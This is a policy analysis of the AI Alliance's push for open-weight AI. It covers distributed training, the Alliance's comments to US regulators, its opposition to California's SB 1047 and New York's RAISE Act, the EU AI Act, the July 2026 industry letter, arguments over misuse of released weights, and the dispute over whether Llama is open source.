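The Alliance says distributed training can already match conventional training. Some evidence supports this for small models. Flower Labs (2025), now a Tapestry partner, used federated training to build a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in October 2024, well before Tapestry began. By comparison, Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many total parameters.

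An experiment with nanochat, a small open model, was less encouraging. When researchers pretrained it with DiLoCo, its prediction error was competitive with that of a conventionally trained version, but after the later stages of training it scored worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Switching to conventional training for those stages did not fix the problem. A good result in pretraining is therefore not enough to show that the finished model will match a conventionally trained one.

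Tapestry must also improve on what its members could do alone. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a model that one Indian team built with government support. The team trained the 26.3-billion-parameter model on 6.5 trillion tokens in 39 languages. In a comparison with seven open-weight models of similar size, it ranked fourth on two Indian-language benchmarks. The model is well short of the frontier, which supports the Alliance's case for pooling resources, but it is respectable, and the team built it without an international consortium.

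The roadmap calls for a small base model, trained from scratch, by the end of 2026. Larger runs and the first government and industry uses would follow in early 2027. A frontier-scale effort would begin that summer if the project has enough computing power, data and capital. The coalition hopes to attract 10,000 GPU-years of computing power but has not said how much it has secured. If the chips are similar, 10,000 GPU-years is nearly three times what Meta reported using to train its largest Llama model of 2024, which took about 31 million GPU-hours, or 3,500 GPU-years. The leading models of 2027 will probably need far more computing power than those of 2024.

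Milestone One, scheduled for September to November 2026, was meant to address the problems that the first test exposed. Its three teams were to train across many sites with unequal hardware, close the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and write data rules that partners could sign. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, joined for this stage. No results have been found. At the end of November, the newest post on the AI Alliance blog, dated 5 November, was about a design for sovereign AI systems in India.

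## What does it ask of lawmakers, and how strong are the objections?

The AI Alliance wants lawmakers to let developers release open weights, and to hold the people who adapt or deploy a model responsible for how they use it. It has argued this in three US federal consultations and two state fights, and its Association plans a wider campaign through 2027. The argument works well against rules that assume a developer still controls a model after releasing it, but less well against rules about testing a model before release.

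### Three federal consultations

In February 2024, the NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. The inquiry was for a report to the president and put no duties on developers. The coalition drafted a reply, according to the AI Alliance's *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*. In July the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should collect evidence and be ready to act on specific risks. The AI Alliance welcomed the report. Nothing public shows how much the coalition's comment influenced the result.

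That summer, NIST published voluntary draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. It recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and adjust its behaviour after release. The AI Alliance objected that nobody can do this with weights that others have already downloaded. It asked NIST to consider "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that of existing technology, and to give more of the responsibility to the companies that deploy models.

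In its comment, the Alliance did accept that open developers should identify the most serious misuse risks, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, publish safety guides and set up ways to report harmful outputs. It also complained that NIST assumed safeguards that did not yet exist, and called for research to develop them. A sceptic could argue that the lack of safeguards is a reason to delay a release that no one can reverse. NIST's second draft, in January 2025, gave more attention to marginal risk and open models, as the Alliance and others had wanted.

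The third consultation was for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In March 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) asked the White House not to impose export controls on open models. Because people abroad can download weights posted online, such controls could in practice stop a developer from posting them. The Alliance also wanted federal agencies to prioritize open models where feasible, and Congress to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This resource gives researchers a shared pool of computing power and data.

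The plan that followed in July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release weights. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, so the plan is poor evidence of the Alliance's influence.

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer no longer controls

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Releasing a model's weights would have affected each of the bill's main duties differently.

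| Duty in the final bill | What it meant once others had the weights |
|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft and unsafe changes | Applied only to copies the developer controlled |
| Be able to shut the model down | Applied only to copies the developer controlled |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including by modified copies | The developer had to rely mostly on testing and safeguards from before the release |
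| Make harms traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible | Difficult, since the developer could not see private use |
| Publish a redacted safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year | Still possible |

Under the bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training a model, and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, would have become the developer of a new model and taken on the duties. For smaller modifications, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the modified copy would not cause critical harm. People can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have had to plan for such changes.

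CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, compared this to making an engine manufacturer automatically liable for whatever someone later built around the engine. In a letter on the R Street Institute website, a coalition called the bill a gradual "phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Supporters replied in a Brookings article that existing law required developers to take reasonable care, and that the shutdown duty covered only copies they controlled. A late amendment also limited the state's power to sue before a disaster.

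The supporters were right about the shutdown duty, and a duty of reasonable care would not have made developers automatically liable. But the bill would have been harder on open developers. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse and block users, while an open developer would need good reason to think its model was safe enough even without its safeguards. That would be fairly easy to show for a weak model and much harder for one that could help cause a catastrophe.

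The AI Alliance had criticized the bill in May 2024. Before Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign it, the coalition said in a short statement that "those concerns remain" and backed a veto. The statement doesn't discuss the amendments. Among the coalition's members, Meta also opposed the bill in its own name, while Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Fortune (2024) that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's earlier positions. Jernite still thought the bill reflected a misunderstanding of how people build AI, since it could also affect models from public or charitable organizations.

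Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This was not the Alliance's main complaint, and the Alliance was also one of many opponents. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists others, including the venture capital firm a16z and the state's manufacturers' association.

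### New York's RAISE Act

The debate continued in New York, where the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

In a letter to the legislature's leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) called the bill's duties "unworkable" and said the bill would probably amount to a ban on releasing large open models in the state. The Alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, and that start-ups would lose free models they depend on. It also called the amount of computing used in training a bad measure of risk, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

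Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that all of the bill's requirements were compatible with open-source AI. The security rules covered only models within the developer's control, and the bill had no provisions on responsibility for modified versions.

Encode's reply weakens the claim of an outright ban, but the release rule would have been stricter in practice for open developers, for the same reason as in California. The Alliance is right that computing power is a crude measure. However, using it spares most start-ups from direct regulation, and the letter offered no alternative.

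That November the Alliance began running ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025) estimated in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version of the bill with lower fines and no release ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the signed version closely matches SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

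The Alliance got much of what it wanted, but it was a small part of the opposition. The San Francisco Public Press reported a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign by technology interests in both states.

New York's law comes into force in January 2027, so its effect on open models is still unknown. SB 53, which requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, has applied since January 2026, and it did not stop Meta from releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open that October. This is weak evidence about what the release ban would have done, since the ban never became law.

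### A quieter role in Europe

The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they release the weights. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

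No Alliance submission on the Act or the code has turned up. Its founders disagreed about the code, which would have made a joint position difficult. The European Commission lists IBM and ServiceNow as signatories but not Meta, which publicly refused to sign.

The AI Alliance instead held a roundtable with ETH Zurich in June 2025, with more than 30 participants. *Responsible and Strategic Open Source AI Innovation in Europe and Beyond* (Kijewski, McBride and colleagues, 2025) lists four priorities from the discussion: a shared understanding of open-source AI, better supporting infrastructure, informed and flexible regulation, and use of Europe's existing strengths. These are broad enough for both supporters and opponents of the code to accept. The Alliance also set up a European working group, whose topics include copyright and payment for training data.

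### The 2026–27 campaign

The AI Alliance says its Association will use members' dues for four kinds of work through 2027:

- a publicity campaign with press coverage, expert voices and public sign-ons
- explainers on key policy topics
- briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies
- an AI policy framework modelled on the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"

The Clinton administration published the original framework in 1997. Under it, the private sector was to lead the development of the internet, and governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary laws simple and predictable. The Association has not set out what an AI version would contain, but its choice of this framework suggests that it wants light regulation.

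At a webinar in July 2026, the AI Alliance extended the comparison, saying that open-source AI was at its "1994 moment". It likened today's closed models to the early online services that kept customers inside their own networks before open standards let anyone build a website. The comparison is fair as an argument about competition, but an internet standard only specifies how computers exchange data. Model weights contain abilities, some of which could be dangerous, and a frontier model costs far more to make than a written standard.

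### The July 2026 letter

The Association tells prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". Yet that summer, much of the American technology industry publicly defended open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this defense was prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones.

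The companies' letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories on 24 July. It asks policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data sets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks them not to treat all distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft.

OpenAI and Google were not on the first list but joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the best-known holdout. By August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 250 names.

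The AI Alliance is on neither list, and there is no public evidence that it helped with the letter. Its members IBM, Meta, Hugging Face, ServiceNow, Dell and the Linux Foundation signed the first version themselves. The Alliance had set up an association to speak for the industry on open models, but some of its most important members made their most prominent joint statement on the subject without it.

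### The case for open weights

The letter and the Alliance's own comments make three main arguments. The first is that open models increase competition. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so providers compete on price, and a small firm can adapt one instead of paying to train its own. Closed developers must then offer something better or cheaper. This competition depends on someone continuing to pay for training and give away the result, which Meta now does only for some models.

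Open weights also let outside researchers run any test they like, study the parameters directly and repeat an experiment on a version that won't change. With a closed model, the developer decides what access they get. But open weights alone don't reveal the training data, and a researcher who finds a flaw can't fix the copies other people are already using.

Local control is the most straightforward benefit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, keep patient records there and continue using the same version for as long as it likes.

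### Nobody can recall released weights

The most serious objection is that a release is permanent. The letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds that users can remove the safeguards "with minimal effort" and that thousands of versions without them already circulate. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict it for everyone.

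Evidence from 2026 strengthens the objection. Lawfare describes an evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, with two leading closed models released one to two months before it. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In an assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected most attackers outside the best-equipped states to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Restricting open models would therefore remove only one of these attackers' sources.

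Supporters of open weights reply that the same models help people find and repair flaws. The NCSC assessment supports this, since the agency judged that capable open models were likely to lower barriers for both attackers and defenders. Supporters also argue that an American release adds little danger if attackers can already download a similar model from China.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. If ten releases each make attacks 2% more common than before, attacks rise by about 22% in total, even though each release seems minor. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

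The defensive argument is weakest in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but Anthropic argues that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defences would take years. Anthropic says it does not want to ban open weights, and it calls for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It sells closed models and would benefit from weaker open competition, but the concern about biology doesn't depend on its commercial interest.

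The Alliance and Anthropic are closer on testing than they appear in the public argument. The Alliance told NIST that open developers should test for misuse before release. The remaining dispute is over whether the law should require such tests and whether a bad result should prevent a release. The Alliance opposed the RAISE Act, which at that stage would have blocked releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

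### Is Llama open source?

The Open Source Initiative said in 2023 that Llama 2's licence was not open source, because it banned certain purposes and restricted commercial use by companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. In 2025, the Initiative said that Meta's newer licences were still not open source. By then Meta had also denied companies based in the EU the right to build on some Llama models that process images, which is awkward for a coalition that promotes sovereign AI.

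The Alliance avoided the dispute in its March 2025 comment by calling it "premature" to adopt a formal definition of open-source AI. It called a model "open" if its weights were publicly available under a permissive licence for research and commercial use. Llama may not qualify even under this looser definition, because permissive licences normally have fewer conditions than Llama's. The same month, the Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked the administration to rely on the OSI's definition.

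The Alliance is right that experts still disagree about what counts as open-source AI, especially about how much training data a developer must share. But the Llama dispute is about restrictions on use, which the older definition of open-source software already rules out. The wording matters when a law gives open-source models special treatment. For example, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users. Most of the Alliance's arguments about competition and local control would still hold if it said "open weights" instead of "open source", as the July letter does.

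### Whose views does it represent?

Field accuses universities of lending their standing to industry lobbying. The Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Dartmouth when it ran its ads against the RAISE Act. Field asked nine universities and engineering schools whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern responded, and it gave no comment before publication. The lack of comment doesn't show whether the schools agreed with the ads.

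The Alliance's wording gives the charge some support. In its letter on the RAISE Act, the Alliance claimed to represent the open-source AI community, including "academic experts, and nonprofits". It went further in its SB 1047 statement, writing "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns". No published procedure for asking the whole membership to approve such statements has turned up. Only the top two tiers of paying members have a formal say in policy.

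In the Alliance's defence, universities chose to join a coalition that openly promotes open-source AI, and many academics depend on open models for their research. The Alliance signed the New York letter as an association, without listing individual universities. It also stated in its comments to NIST and the White House that they did not reflect the views of any particular member.

The criticism holds for the New York letter and the SB 1047 statement, which had no such disclaimer. The Alliance could answer it by naming the members that approve each statement, as the companies behind the July letter did.
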